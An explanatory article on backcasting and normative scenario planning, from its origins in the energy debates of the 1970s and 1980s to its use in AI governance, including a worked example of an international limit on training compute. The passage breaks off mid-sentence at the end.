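# Backcasting and normative scenarios for advanced AI

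## What backcasting is

Backcasting is a way of planning in which people choose a desired future and then work backward to the steps and decisions that would lead to it. Amory Lovins and John Robinson developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, in disputes over energy supply. Planners have since used it for transport, farming, companies and cities, and more recently to plan for the arrival of very powerful AI.

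Suppose a government fears that a company will build superintelligence before anyone has made enough progress on alignment. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, and alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend for it. The government is worried about frontier developers, the handful of companies (including OpenAI and Anthropic) that train the most capable AI models. So it wants a limit on the largest training runs, the long computations in which a developer builds a model out of data. It also wants other countries to keep to the limit, and it wants to be able to check that they do. It picks 1 January 2034 as its target date.

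In a backcast, the government's planners begin on that date, with the limit in force, and ask what must have been true a year earlier. Presumably the checks were already running as a trial, since no state would rely for its security on a system nobody had used. A year before that, the checking equipment must have been going into data centres, so somebody had already designed it, manufactured it and persuaded rival governments that it would not spy on them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. If the trial starts in January 2033, that effort has to start by January 2028.

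The *end state* is the condition of the world that a backcast takes as its target, here the limit in force on 1 January 2034. A *milestone* is a dated, checkable condition that must hold for a given path to continue, such as "checking equipment installed in every large data centre by the end of 2032". "Better international cooperation by 2032" is not a milestone, because nobody could tell whether it had happened. A *pathway* is an ordered set of milestones and decisions linking the present to the end state. There may be several pathways to the limit, such as one through a treaty among many states and another through a deal between the two or three states that own most of the chips.

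A backcasting study can describe an end state without the full pathway to it. Mander, Bows and colleagues (2008), in *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I*, reviewed earlier British energy scenarios and found two sets that took a backcasting approach. Both described the energy system the country would need in 2050, but not the full transition to it.

### Compute and verification

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) expresses a limit on training runs as a threshold, the maximum number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a run may take. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic. *Compute* means the specialised chips that do this arithmetic and, by extension, the amount of arithmetic they do.

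Harack and colleagues favor measuring compute over the data and algorithms that also go into AI because chips are physical objects, so states can put checkable controls on them more easily. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that developers cannot do without compute and that large-scale development is detectable.

Harack and colleagues define *verification* as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) defines it more modestly, as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. The more modest definition is probably the one to keep in mind, since every known tool is imperfect and states would have to combine several.

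To enforce the 2034 limit, inspectors would have to catch two kinds of cheating identified by Wasil and colleagues: training runs over the threshold and unauthorised data centres. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's digest of Scher's report, lists two corresponding jobs, which are to locate the chips and then confirm that the known chips are not doing large-scale training. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme for the second job. States would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build another data centre, inspected and trusted by both sides, to run the checks without exposing anyone's secrets. Each of these steps is a candidate milestone.

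The word "superintelligence" has become ambiguous. Since an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies have been instructed to write "superintelligence" where they used to write "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). US government documents will therefore apply the word to ordinary chatbots, while AI developers and researchers still usually use it to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

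### Forecasting and ordinary planning

A forecaster projects present trends forward. According to the United Nations, the compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. If that pace held from the start of 2027 to the start of 2034, compute would double fourteen times, growing by a factor of about 16,000. Such a projection is useful, but backcasting has a different purpose. Mander and colleagues write that forward-looking scenarios show "where we will be", while backcasting scenarios show "how to get to where we want to be".

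Forecasting and backcasting also rest on different views of what drives events. Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, adapt a comparison by the Swedish researcher Dreborg. In this comparison, forecasting focuses on causes, dominant trends and marginal adjustments to those trends. Backcasting considers intentions as well as causes, and focuses on a social problem that needs solving and the scope of human choice. A model of travel demand, for example, can calculate kilometres driven from incomes and fuel prices, but it can't easily represent a parliament's decision to change policy.

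In practice, people mix the methods. Almost every backcast includes a forecast, because planners need to know how far the present course would miss the target.

Ordinary planning also differs from backcasting in that the planners have already agreed on both the goal and the means. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a British handbook for civil servants, reproduces a government roadmap of August 2022 for self-driving vehicles. The roadmap schedules primary legislation to go through Parliament in 2022 and 2023, consultation on secondary legislation in 2023 and 2024, and a framework to be in place in 2025. The planners already knew that a new class of vehicle needs a statute, regulations and an approval scheme, so their work was to put these steps in order, starting from the present. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) recommends backcasting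 for the opposite situation, in which it is unclear how to reach the desired future or whether anyone can. The distinction isn't sharp, though. The British handbook lists backcasting and roadmapping under the same heading, and in its most thorough programme a team does a backcast first and draws a roadmap afterwards.

### When it is worth doing

The usual advice has to do with horizon, trends and choice.

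In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) proposed backcasting for changes over 20 to 100 years. Over a shorter span, most of what exists today will remain. Geurs and van Wee estimate that renewing the entire stock of road vehicles, trains, ships and aircraft takes at least 15 to 30 years, so a planner who looks only ten years ahead will mostly be describing the present fleet.

In *Backcasting*, Holmberg and Robert (2000) find the method particularly helpful when present trends are part of the problem. Dutch car traffic, for example, grew by about 25% between 1990 and 2000 despite policies to curb it. Extending that trend would have given planners a good estimate of future traffic but no help in reducing it. A government that wants to limit training compute is in much the same position, since projecting further doublings doesn't show how to limit them.

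Backcasting also requires an outcome that people's choices can affect, which rules out something like the date of the next eclipse. *Integrated Backcasting* (Wilson et al., 2006) describes an analysis in which people resolve current problems through choice, where dominant trends would otherwise constrain the solutions.

AI fits the second and third conditions well and the first one awkwardly. The limit in the example is seven years away, and *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation and not a prediction, looks about fourteen years ahead. Such short horizons may matter less for AI than for transport, since data-centre operators replace chips much sooner than shipping lines replace ships. But Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes AI counterparts to the international nuclear inspectorate and the Non-Proliferation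 Treaty, and expects that building such institutions may take years or decades.

### The steps

There is no standard recipe. Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, set five published versions side by side and found most of them broadly similar. Allowing for variations, a team doing a backcast will:

1. set the goal and the constraints on it;
2. describe the present;
3. describe the end state in detail;
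4. work back from it;
5. check the path forward;
6. choose the first actions.

Damsø and colleagues' case, the Danish Region of Zealand, shows what the first three involve. The goal was an entirely renewable energy supply by 2050. The constraints were that the region should produce the energy itself and not import biomass, because growing fuel crops elsewhere can change land use there.

They used 2008 as the present, when the region's energy demand was 96 petajoules (a petajoule is a thousand trillion joules) and oil was the largest single source. As part of the backcast, they then forecast that demand would reach 187 petajoules by 2050 if left unchecked, and that savings and efficiency measures could hold it to 75. The region had 129 petajoules of renewable energy available, so the goal is out of reach if demand grows freely but looks comfortably achievable if the savings happen. They drew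 up the end state only after this, as a full balance of sources and uses for 2050, with 41.6 petajoules of surplus electricity for the neighbouring Capital Region.

Backcasting starts with a goal for the future, but it describes the present before the end state. As Damsø and colleagues point out, it is hard to specify future demand and supply without knowing the current system.

Backcasting takes its name from the step of working back. Government Office for Science's *Backcasting* (2024), a worksheet for people who run backcasting workshops, has participants ask what needed to happen, then repeatedly ask what had to happen before that to enable it. A facilitator writing for APF, the Association of Professional Futurists, reports that groups disagree about what success means, use the same words for different things, and skip whole steps, and advises moving back in small increments. Geurs and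 van Wee find gaps in research too, faulting Robinson's outline and most backcasting studies before their own for paying too little attention to the timing of events between the base year and the target year.

Planners then check the path by working forward from the present, asking whether each step makes the next one possible. The British handbook has a quick version in which one group builds a timeline from today to the goal and another builds one from the goal back to today. The groups work for half an hour without seeing each other's timelines, then compare them.

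A forward walk would reveal a flaw in the plan for a compute limit. Harack and colleagues assume, as a pessimistic case, that algorithms may improve fast, so that the same amount of compute yields a much more capable model. A threshold that looked safe in 2028 could then permit, by 2034, the kind of model the government wanted to prevent. The planners would have to go back to the first step and set a threshold that falls over time. Robinson expected this sort of repetition. In his outline, which Geurs and van Wee follow, analysts revise the scenario until it is consistent.

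In the last step, the Government Office for Science has participants sort the critical events by whether they are wholly, partly or not at all within their control. Participants list what to do now about the first two kinds, and work out who controls the third kind and how to influence them. For example, our imaginary government can pay for research on verification hardware next year, but it can't decide whether a rival will let the hardware in.

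### Does a pathway show that the goal is attainable?

Some of the method's founding claims suggest that backcasting can help determine whether a desired future is feasible. Geurs and van Wee quote Robinson's description of backcasting as working backward from a desired end point to determine, among other things, "the physical feasibility of that future". The Government Office for Science is more cautious, telling facilitators in its worksheet that a desired future may not be achievable, especially if the critical factors are outside the participants' control, and that finding this out is a valid result. DPMC adds that people can be over-optimistic even when working backward.

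Part of the difficulty is logical. Working back produces statements of the form "the limit is in force in 2034 only if the equipment is in place by 2032". A statement like that can close a pathway, because one impossible milestone is enough. (It closes only that pathway. Another may get round the obstacle.) It cannot establish that the pathway is open, since a list of conditions that are each possible leaves undecided whether they will all come true. Suppose a pathway has five milestones, and each has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it have held. The chance that all five hold is

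$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

so a plan whose every step looks like a good bet fails two times in three.

"Attainable" can also mean several things. The calculations for Zealand support the claim that the region has enough wind, biomass and other renewable sources if the savings are made, but they don't show whether anyone will make them. Damsø and colleagues acknowledge that the region has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan.

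Geurs and van Wee's Dutch transport study is harder to interpret. Its targets for 2030 included an 80% cut in carbon dioxide from 1990 levels, and they concluded that the country could meet the study's criteria only with a substantial increase in technological development, stringent changes in behaviour, and changes in economic structures at an international level. Between 1990 and 2000, carbon dioxide emissions from transport had risen by about 30%. The backcast is compatible with reading the conclusion either as a demonstration that the goal is attainable under those conditions or as an indirect way of saying that it is not attainable. Geurs and van Wee themselves hold that the method's merits lie largely in discovery (finding ideas) and not in justification (demonstrating that results are valid).

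The 2034 limit has the same gap. Harack and colleagues' estimate depends heavily on its assumption of five years of serious effort. The date may hold if Belfield's institutions take years to build, but if they take decades, it was already out of reach when the government chose it. To find out which, the planners would need evidence that working backward can't supply, such as how long comparable inspectorates took to build and what made rival states accept them.

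## Origins in the energy disputes of the 1970s and 1980s

Backcasting grew out of an argument over how to plan energy supply. Lovins recalls in *A trip down the soft energy path* that American planners used to extrapolate past growth in energy demand and build enough supply to meet the projected demand. The oil shock of 1973 made this look expensive. Planners still expected demand to grow, but cheap oil and gas seemed to be running out, so they proposed to rely on coal, nuclear power and offshore drilling.

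### Planning from a forecast

A great deal depended on the forecast. President Ford's energy programme assumed that electricity use would grow by 6.5% a year between 1976 and 1985. Over ten years that compounds to

$$1.065^{10} \approx 1.88,$$

so the country would need almost twice as much electricity. According to Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, projections of this kind called for about 180 large coal-fired power stations and more than 140 nuclear reactors within the decade. Lovins put the programme's cost at over $1 trillion and calculated that the new plants alone would absorb about three-quarters of the country's net private investment. Energy had recently needed a quarter. Assuming growth of 5.5% instead would have cut the bill by about 18%. Yet as late as 1972 the Federal Power Commission and the Department of the Interior were forecasting demand without allowing for either conservation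 or the effect of prices.

A forecast like this can help to bring itself about. The 1976 article describes this sort of planning as "extrapolating trend into destiny by self-fulfilling prophecy". Suppose a utility expects demand to double and orders power stations to match. It has to pay for them whether or not anyone wants the electricity, so it offers discounts to large users. Builders put electric heating into new houses, and nobody has much reason to pay for insulation. Ten years later demand has doubled, and the planners conclude that they were right. American regulation also encouraged utilities to sell more electricity. Lovins notes that until about 2001, utilities in 48 states earned more by doing so.

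Lovins also described how the prophecy can defeat itself. Building programmes drained the utilities' cash, so they raised prices. Customers then bought less than expected, which left the utilities with even less money to pay for plants they no longer needed. Whether the prophecy fulfils or defeats itself presumably depends on how soon customers feel the cost, since discounts and subsidies hide it and price rises pass it on.

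The habit of treating electricity demand as fixed has survived. *The Road Not Yet Taken*, an essay from the American energy non-profit RMI, argues that forecasters typically treat demand from data centres this way, although their forecasts already influence what utilities build.

### Lovins's hard and soft paths

Lovins was a 28-year-old physicist and the British representative of the environmental group Friends of the Earth when *Foreign Affairs* published his "Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?" in October 1976. The article compared two paths the United States could follow over the next 50 years. The *hard path*, roughly the official one, was a rapid expansion of large, centralised technologies, above all to generate electricity. On the *soft path*, the country would use energy much more efficiently and move to renewable sources, burning fossil fuels sparingly in the meantime. Soft technologies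 also had to suit the scale and kind of energy people needed, so Lovins didn't count huge solar collectors in the desert as soft.

The reasoning starts from end uses, the things people want energy for, such as warm rooms, light and transport. By Lovins's count, 58% of the energy that reached American users went to heat and 38% to mechanical motion, mostly in vehicles. Only about 8% went to jobs that required electricity, such as lighting, electronics and industrial motors. But electricity was already meeting 13% of end-use needs, and generating it took 29% of the country's fossil fuel, because power stations lose about two-thirds of the fuel's energy as waste heat. Lovins compared using a nuclear reactor to warm a room by a few tens of degrees to "cutting butter with a chainsaw".

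If the goal is to keep a room warm, insulation is a direct alternative to a power station. Lovins thought that technical measures such as insulation could double the benefit people got from each unit of energy by shortly after 2000, with little or no change in how they lived.

The end state was an economy running almost entirely on renewable energy by 2025. Lovins wrote that the soft-path chart "works backward from a strategic goal" to find what has to happen and when. The country would have to deploy renewables widely before the worst of the decline in oil and gas. Until then, Lovins expected cleaner ways of burning coal to fill the gap. They could do so only if demand stayed low, so work on efficiency had to begin at once. This is a backcast in outline, with few dated milestones, and Lovins described the proportions on the charts as "only indicative and illustrative".

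Lovins also claimed that the two paths exclude each other. Money, skilled workers and political effort that go into reactors are not available for insulation and solar heating. Large energy systems also create companies, agencies and habits that make small systems harder to adopt. Earlier energy transitions had run on cheap fossil fuel, and there might be only enough left to power one more. If this is right, people have to choose their end state early, because each year on the wrong path makes the other harder to reach.

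*A Critique of Amory Lovins' Soft Energy Path* (Simard, 1978) summarised three reviews that consultants wrote for the US government's nuclear research division. All three rejected Lovins' claim that the hard and soft paths were mutually exclusive. The Energy Research Group wrote that hard and soft technologies "can and must co-exist". Reviewers at the University of California, Davis, regretted that Lovins had dismissed promising combinations of the two in advance.

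### The curves and the record

Simard also gives figures for Lovins's curves in quads (quadrillion British thermal units). One quad is about eleven times the energy that the Danish Region of Zealand used in 2008. The figures are for primary energy, which includes the energy that power stations and refineries lose. The actual figures below come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026).

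| US primary energy (quads) | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total on the soft path | 95 | 63 |
| Actual total | 96.7 | 96.3 |
| Renewables on the soft path | 35 (37%) | virtually all |
| Actual renewables | 4.1 (4%) | 8.8 (9%) |

Total energy demand in 2000 was within 2% of Lovins's soft path. Most official projections had been higher, at 130 to 170 quads, and the estimates that the Energy Research Group collected averaged 118.8. After 2000, the soft path had demand falling by a third, to 63 quads in 2025, a figure the Davis reviewers had called exceptionally low. Actual demand hardly changed over that period, and in 2025 it was 53% above the soft path.

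Lovins's figures for renewables were much further off. He had them growing from 5 quads in 1985 to 35 in 2000, but they supplied 4.0 quads in 1985 and 4.1 in 2000. Donovan, Hamester and Rattien, another of the consultancies in Simard's summary, had called his figures "highly improbable" and cited projections, which proved correct, that renewables would supply 4% to 6% of energy in 2000 under favourable conditions.

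The comparison is slightly complicated by a change the EIA made in September 2023 to how it converts electricity from sources such as wind and sunlight into primary energy, according to its *Monthly Energy Review* (2024). The older method gave renewables more weight. EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2008) put them at 4.7 quads for 1975, while the agency's current figure for that year is 2.5. Even if the 2025 figure were twice as large, renewables would supply less than a fifth of the total.

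Lovins defends the backcast by saying that the article offered foresight and was never a forecast, and that renewables were supposed to grow with "aggressive support". Instead, federal policy was largely hostile for 32 of the next 40 years, and renewables took off only around 2010, "roughly 35 years late". This defence is fair if the soft path was a claim about what the country could do. But political support was part of what the pathway needed, and the defence would excuse almost any shortfall, since someone can always say that the support was missing.

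The United States used almost exactly as much energy in 2000 as Lovins's soft path had projected, even though the country did not take that path. The match therefore can't show that his pathway worked, but it does show that the country could do without the enormous growth in energy use that official planners had treated as a requirement, which was a large part of Lovins's case.

Lovins admits one main error, which was more about conditions at the time than about the future. In 1976 experts thought natural gas was a scarce by-product of oil, so the article used coal as the bridge fuel. American gas turned out to be abundant, and Lovins would now use it instead of coal.

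Lovins claimed that the hard and soft paths were mutually exclusive, but the country has used both. In 2025 it got 8.2 quads from nuclear power and 8.8 from renewables, alongside 79.2 from fossil fuels. Lovins still maintains that events have borne out his claim, because hard and soft technologies compete every day for market share and political influence. They do compete, but they also coexist, and the record supports only the weaker claim that investment in one path can slow the other.

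### The Swedish and Canadian studies

Researchers elsewhere soon took up the approach. *Decentralized Energy Studies* (Wallace, 1980), written for the US Solar Energy Research Institute, described twenty studies from eleven countries.

*Solar Sweden* (1977), by Thomas Johansson and Peter Steen, set a particularly strict target. By 2015 Sweden would run entirely on its own renewable energy while producing twice as many goods and services as in 1975. Johansson and Steen estimated how much energy this would take and how much the country could get from sources such as sunlight, wind, rivers and plant matter. They based the costs of the new systems and the speed of their introduction on what people could already foresee for the 1980s. They measured costs by the labour needed to build and run the system, because a figure in kronor would depend on assumptions about capital markets and discount rates.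 They later returned to the subject in *Solar versus Nuclear*.

Wallace's survey concludes that renewables could supply most or all of the energy industrial countries need, even in a climate like Sweden's, if people use energy efficiently and real energy prices double or triple by 2025.

In Canada, about 20 environmentalists and energy researchers met at Trent University over the Thanksgiving weekend of 1978. With Lovins's help, they organised a soft-path study for each of the ten provinces, covering 1975 to 2025. The teams accepted official population projections and conventional economic growth, so that nobody could accuse them of saving energy by making Canadians poorer. They worked out what people would use energy for in 2025, how efficiently they could use it, and which renewable sources could meet the remaining demand. Then they worked backward to find which technologies the provinces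 would have to deploy, and when. David Brooks and Sean Casey, who wrote the guide to the project, reported that a society run on renewable energy looked viable even under high growth forecasts.

In *Canadian Energy Futures* (1977), John Robinson and colleagues had instead assumed several levels of energy consumption for 2025 and asked what changes in technology and policy would produce each one. They chose the levels without using forecasts of population or economic growth, so that they could examine what each level would imply for both.

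The general agreement among these studies is only limited evidence for their conclusions. Friends of the Earth, which was campaigning for soft paths, compiled the survey and selected the studies for their relevance to decentralised energy. As Wallace says, each study also built on the ones before it, so if an early team was too optimistic about how fast solar heating could spread, later teams could easily have repeated the mistake.

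### Costs, politics and values

The criticism of Lovins's article filled a Senate hearing record four inches thick. Much of the argument was about money. Lovins estimated that building enough nuclear capacity to deliver the equivalent of one barrel of oil a day cost $200,000 to $300,000 in 1976 dollars. Saving the same amount of energy often cost less than $3,500. The estimates for renewables were higher than for saving energy, at $50,000 to $60,000 for solar heating and up to about $200,000 for wind power.

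The Energy Research Group replied that Lovins had overestimated the cost of nuclear power. It also objected to treating thermodynamic efficiency as the final test, arguing that if electric heating wastes fuel but is still cheaper, it must save something else, such as labour or capital. It then worked out what the soft path would require by 2000. Factories would have to convert 60% of their steam boilers to coal-fired systems that also generate electricity. Nearly every home and commercial building would need solar heating, and alcohol made from plant matter would have to meet 40% of transport demand. The group found these changes "hardly less staggering" than those on the hard path.

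Lovins had made alcohol fuel sound manageable by claiming that an industry 10 to 14 times the size of America's breweries and wineries, measured in gallons, could replace a third of the country's petrol. Donovan, Hamester and Rattien, presumably allowing for the water in beer, put the true multiple at about 150.

Some of the soft-path studies left out costs. Robinson's 1977 study included every technically feasible measure regardless of cost, and a study of Saskatchewan by the province's research council included no economic analysis. Like the figures for Zealand, such studies can show whether there is enough sun and wind, but not whether anyone would pay to use them.

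Critics also doubted that the soft path was politically feasible. Donovan, Hamester and Rattien thought a complete commitment to it assumed "a social consensus never matched before". Lovins acknowledged many institutional barriers, including more than 3,000 building codes and opposition from unions, but thought governments could overcome them with tax incentives and education, without coercion. He argued that the hard path would also require political change, since somebody would have to force through sites for power stations, subsidise the stations and guard the plutonium, so people had to choose "which kinds of social problems" they wanted.

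The same consultants defended Lovins against a cruder objection, that the country would already be on the soft path if it were any good. They pointed out that energy had been cheap, that powerful interests benefited from growth, and that the existing network of pipes and wires discouraged alternatives. These are good explanations of why a sound plan might go unused, but they are also reasons to expect it to stay unused, at least while those conditions lasted.

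The objection about values is harder to settle. Lovins preferred small, local and comprehensible technologies partly because of the society that would go with them. The Davis reviewers replied that the case against large-scale technology was a reason to explore other paths, "not a case for adopting any particular path". In the Canadian guide, Brooks and Casey said openly that they wanted a study's conclusions to flow from its goals, and everyone at the Trent workshop promised to publicise their results to widen political support for soft paths.

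They answered that forecasters also had values but hid them. In the guide, which Wallace reprints, Brooks and Casey argue that typical forecasts already contain the assumptions needed to "prove" that the hard path is essential. Lovins likewise held that every energy policy involves a choice of values and that planners should make it openly. Their argument seems right about the goal, because readers can reject a goal they can see, but it helps less with the steps in between. A team that wants a solar future also decides how quickly builders will install the collectors, and that assumption looks like an ordinary technical estimate.

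### Robinson names the method

Robinson's *Energy backcasting* (1982) reviewed the soft-path studies and presented their shared procedure as a method of policy analysis. The term "backcasting" was already in use by 1978, when participants at the Trent workshop argued about how it differed from forecasting, and Wallace used it in 1980 to describe Robinson's Canadian study. Wilson et al. nonetheless credit Robinson with the term. In a 1982 companion paper, Robinson examined the biases that methods and institutions build into energy forecasts.

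Robinson held that a backcast had to test whether a future was physically feasible and identify the policies needed to reach it. An encyclopedia definition on the website Process Arts includes both purposes and puts the usual end point 25 to 50 years away. A backcast can start from a future that nobody considers likely.

The future examined in a backcast doesn't have to be one that anybody wants. Lovins drew one path to recommend it and another to warn against it. The Canadian study compared the federal policies that a range of paths would require, including hard paths. A minister who favoured nuclear power could have used it to see what that choice would require. This partly answers the objection about values, since the analyst can report what each goal would require and leave the choice to somebody else.

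Interest in such work rose and fell with the price of oil. In *To What End*, Gardner and Robinson (1993) describe a surge of research on energy demand in the late 1970s and early 1980s, a decline after oil prices collapsed, and a revival as people began to worry about the greenhouse effect. By then Robinson had extended the method beyond energy. He wrote *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict* (1990) for national studies of environment and development, within a research programme on the human side of global change, and included advice on bringing natural systems into scenarios of human activity. Experts had chosen the desirable future in the early energy studies, but Dutch and Swedish programmes later involved other people in that choice.

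## Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Lovins said that the soft-path article was never a forecast. Readers can judge a forecast by whether it comes true, but they have to judge a plan by whether it would have worked if people had followed it. Researchers who study the future have tried to make such distinctions systematic by classifying *scenarios*, their word for descriptions of a future state or the events leading to one.

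*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. A *predictive scenario* answers "What will happen?" and describes what its writers expect under stated conditions. An *exploratory scenario* answers "What can happen?" and describes a possible future so that people can prepare for it, without its writers recommending it. A *normative scenario* answers the question of how to reach a particular target. It describes a future chosen because somebody wants it, usually with a path to it. Backcasts are normative scenarios. Robinson's hard paths for Canada are too, though they fit less well because Robinson worked back from a target without endorsing it.

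The division into predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios is one scheme among many. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) compared thirteen schemes and found no agreement on a single one, though the contrast between possible, probable and preferable futures recurred. The word "scenario" is also in dispute. Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who borrowed it from the film industry, would have refused to apply it to predictions, but Börjeson and colleagues apply it to them because many practitioners do.

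### Six subtypes

Each type has two subtypes. The last column of the table applies them to the government that wants to limit training runs by 2034.

| Type | Subtype | General question | The government's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? | How large will the largest training run be in 2034? |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if a specified event occurs? | How large will it be if chip production halves in 2028? |
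| Exploratory | External | What can happen to factors outside the user's control? | How might algorithms and relations between rival states change? |
| Exploratory | Strategic | What can happen if we act in a certain way? | What might follow if we license large data centres? |
| Normative | Preserving | How can we reach the target by adjusting the present system? | Which mix of existing controls would keep runs under the limit? |
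| Normative | Transforming | How can we reach the target when the present system blocks the necessary changes? | What new institutions would let rival states check each other? |

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's projection of the world's food supply to 2050 is a forecast in this sense. According to *Managing uncertainty* (Reilly and Willenbockel, 2010), the organization expected growth in cereal productivity to slow from 2.1% a year in 1961–2001 to 0.6% in 2030–2050, and population growth to slow as well. The forecast didn't fully explore future energy prices. Food prices jumped in 2007, and some analysts partly blamed a rise in biofuel production.

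A what-if study is a group of forecasts that diverge at some event or decision, and none of them has to be the most likely. An international assessment of water use in farming included five such forecasts, each based on a different way of investing to meet food demand in 2050.

Shell's planners moved from predictive to exploratory scenarios. In the late 1960s they looked six years ahead and assumed business as usual. Then an experiment in looking 15 years ahead suggested that the oil market might be about to change drastically, and in 1971 the company began writing several scenarios. The planners first identified what seemed already determined, then varied the important factors that still seemed uncertain.

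External scenarios leave out the user's own decisions so that the user can test each decision against every scenario. Whether a factor is external therefore depends on the user. American export controls on chips, for example, are external for a British minister but a policy choice for US officials.

### Preserving and transforming scenarios

In a preserving scenario, planners assume that the present system can meet the target and look for efficient ways to adjust that system. In *The Field of Scenarios*, Goeminne and Mutombo give the example of choosing the best set of technologies and policies to meet a greenhouse gas emissions target, as some climate models do by minimising cost.

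Planners write a transforming scenario when they think adjustments won't be enough. Goeminne and Mutombo treat backcasting as the main method for writing one. One of their examples is the transport project POSSUM, whose goals included a 25% cut in carbon dioxide emissions and an end to public subsidies for all forms of transport.

If our government tries to enforce its limit with the export controls and reporting rules it already has, the scenario is a preserving one. But if developers can train their models in countries where those rules don't apply, adjusting the rules won't help, and the government needs an international agreement and inspectors. The scenario then becomes a transforming one. The planners switch because they predict that the existing rules will fail, so even the choice between the two normative subtypes depends on a forecast.

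The two kinds of study also give different evidence about whether a goal is attainable. A preserving study can often estimate costs, because the markets and agencies it relies on already exist. If it finds no path, the target may still be attainable under different institutions. A transforming study can consider such institutions, but much of the difficulty then lies in creating them, and there may be no record of what that costs or how long it takes. Goeminne and Mutombo cite a distinction by the French researchers Michel Godet and Fabrice Roubelat between possible futures, which include anything one can imagine, and *realisable* futures, which remain possible once one takes account of constraints. All desirable futures are possible in this loose sense, but some are not realisable.

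### Purpose and cause

Karl Dreborg, the Swedish researcher whose comparison of forecasting and backcasting Geurs and van Wee adapted, gave a philosophical reason for starting from a target in *Essence of Backcasting* (1996). Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. Forecasters explain the future by causes. Given the present state of a system and the regularities in its behaviour, some outcome follows.
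2. People also act for purposes. To explain why a parliament paid for a railway, a historian has to say what the parliament wanted it for.
3. When an outcome depends on what people decide to aim at, present trends leave it partly open.
4. A study that only extends trends will therefore miss some futures that people could bring about on purpose, including some that would solve the problem.

Planners who face a serious social problem should begin with scenarios that describe solutions. *Backcasting* (The Cynefin Company, 2012) quotes Dreborg's requirement that such scenarios "reflect solutions to a specified societal problem".

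French planners had reached a similar view by the 1960s. Their movement, La Prospective, grew out of a centre that Gaston Berger founded in 1957. They looked for the points at which a government could change the course of events. Hughes quotes Pierre Massé, who brought the movement's methods into the national plan, on "making desirable ends a powerful enough lever to act on the present". Hooker argued in a 1988 address, *Towards a Philosophy and Practice of Energy Policy Making*, that policy built on backcasting works better in a complex world because that world changes in response to human decisions. For example, the belief among American utilities in the 1970s that demand would grow helped to make it grow.

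Still, each step on a path to the target needs causes that come before it. A limit on training runs in 2034 can't cause anything in 2028, but the government's wish for a limit can, along with its money, its engineers and its influence over other states. A forecaster could in principle include that wish among the causes, much as pollsters forecast how people will vote. This weakens the third premise. Trends leave the outcome open partly because a trend line omits some of the causes, and a better forecast might leave it less open.

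Dreborg's view is compatible with the Cynefin Company's point that backcasting assumes causality, just as forecasting does, and adds purpose to it. The argument is a good reason to use backcasting to find solutions, which is where Geurs and van Wee also saw most of its merit. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on invasive species, says that backcasting lets planners consider "even impossibly optimistic futures". This is useful in a workshop, provided someone later checks whether the futures are possible.

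The Cynefin Company suggests that in energy policy, political support may be highly uncertain, but scientists and engineers can determine objectively whether the necessary steps are feasible. This approach works for insulation but less well for an international limit on compute, because many of the necessary steps are decisions by other governments with their own aims. The early French planners realised that even within one country, the state could not build the future it wanted without the consent of many others. They hoped to win that consent with "scientific utopias", pictures of the future attractive enough for different groups to share.

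### AI 2027 and AI Scenarios 2030

The typology has spread to research on computing and AI. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of the field, uses its three questions. So does *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), a study of generative AI in the news, which describes exploratory scenarios as the most suitable for assessing AI's effects.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe, period by period, how companies might build superhuman AI within a few years. They say that their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that the scenario is not a recommendation. Consistent with that goal, they wrote each period in turn without aiming for any particular ending. When they had finished, they discarded the whole scenario and wrote it again.

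They then added a second branch because they also wanted to show "a more hopeful way things could end". The result is a what-if scenario with two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. The second ending is partly normative because they set out to find a hopeful one, though they still tried to start it from roughly the same premises.

A predictive scenario needn't describe what its authors think will probably happen. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 about when they had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can. They wrote that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published the scenario, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. So they thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2027.

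A predictive scenario can be tested by waiting to see what happens. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021. AI 2027 says that scenario correctly predicted broad American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though it got many other things wrong.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is exploratory. It describes five futures, from "Slow Burn", in which AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, to "Take-Off", in which it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office says they are "not predictions" and doesn't estimate how likely they are. It also leaves out any intervention by the British government, so that officials can test their policies against each future. Börjeson and colleagues would call these external scenarios.

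For the first set, which the office developed in 2023, it chose five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes. That makes

$$2^5 = 32$$

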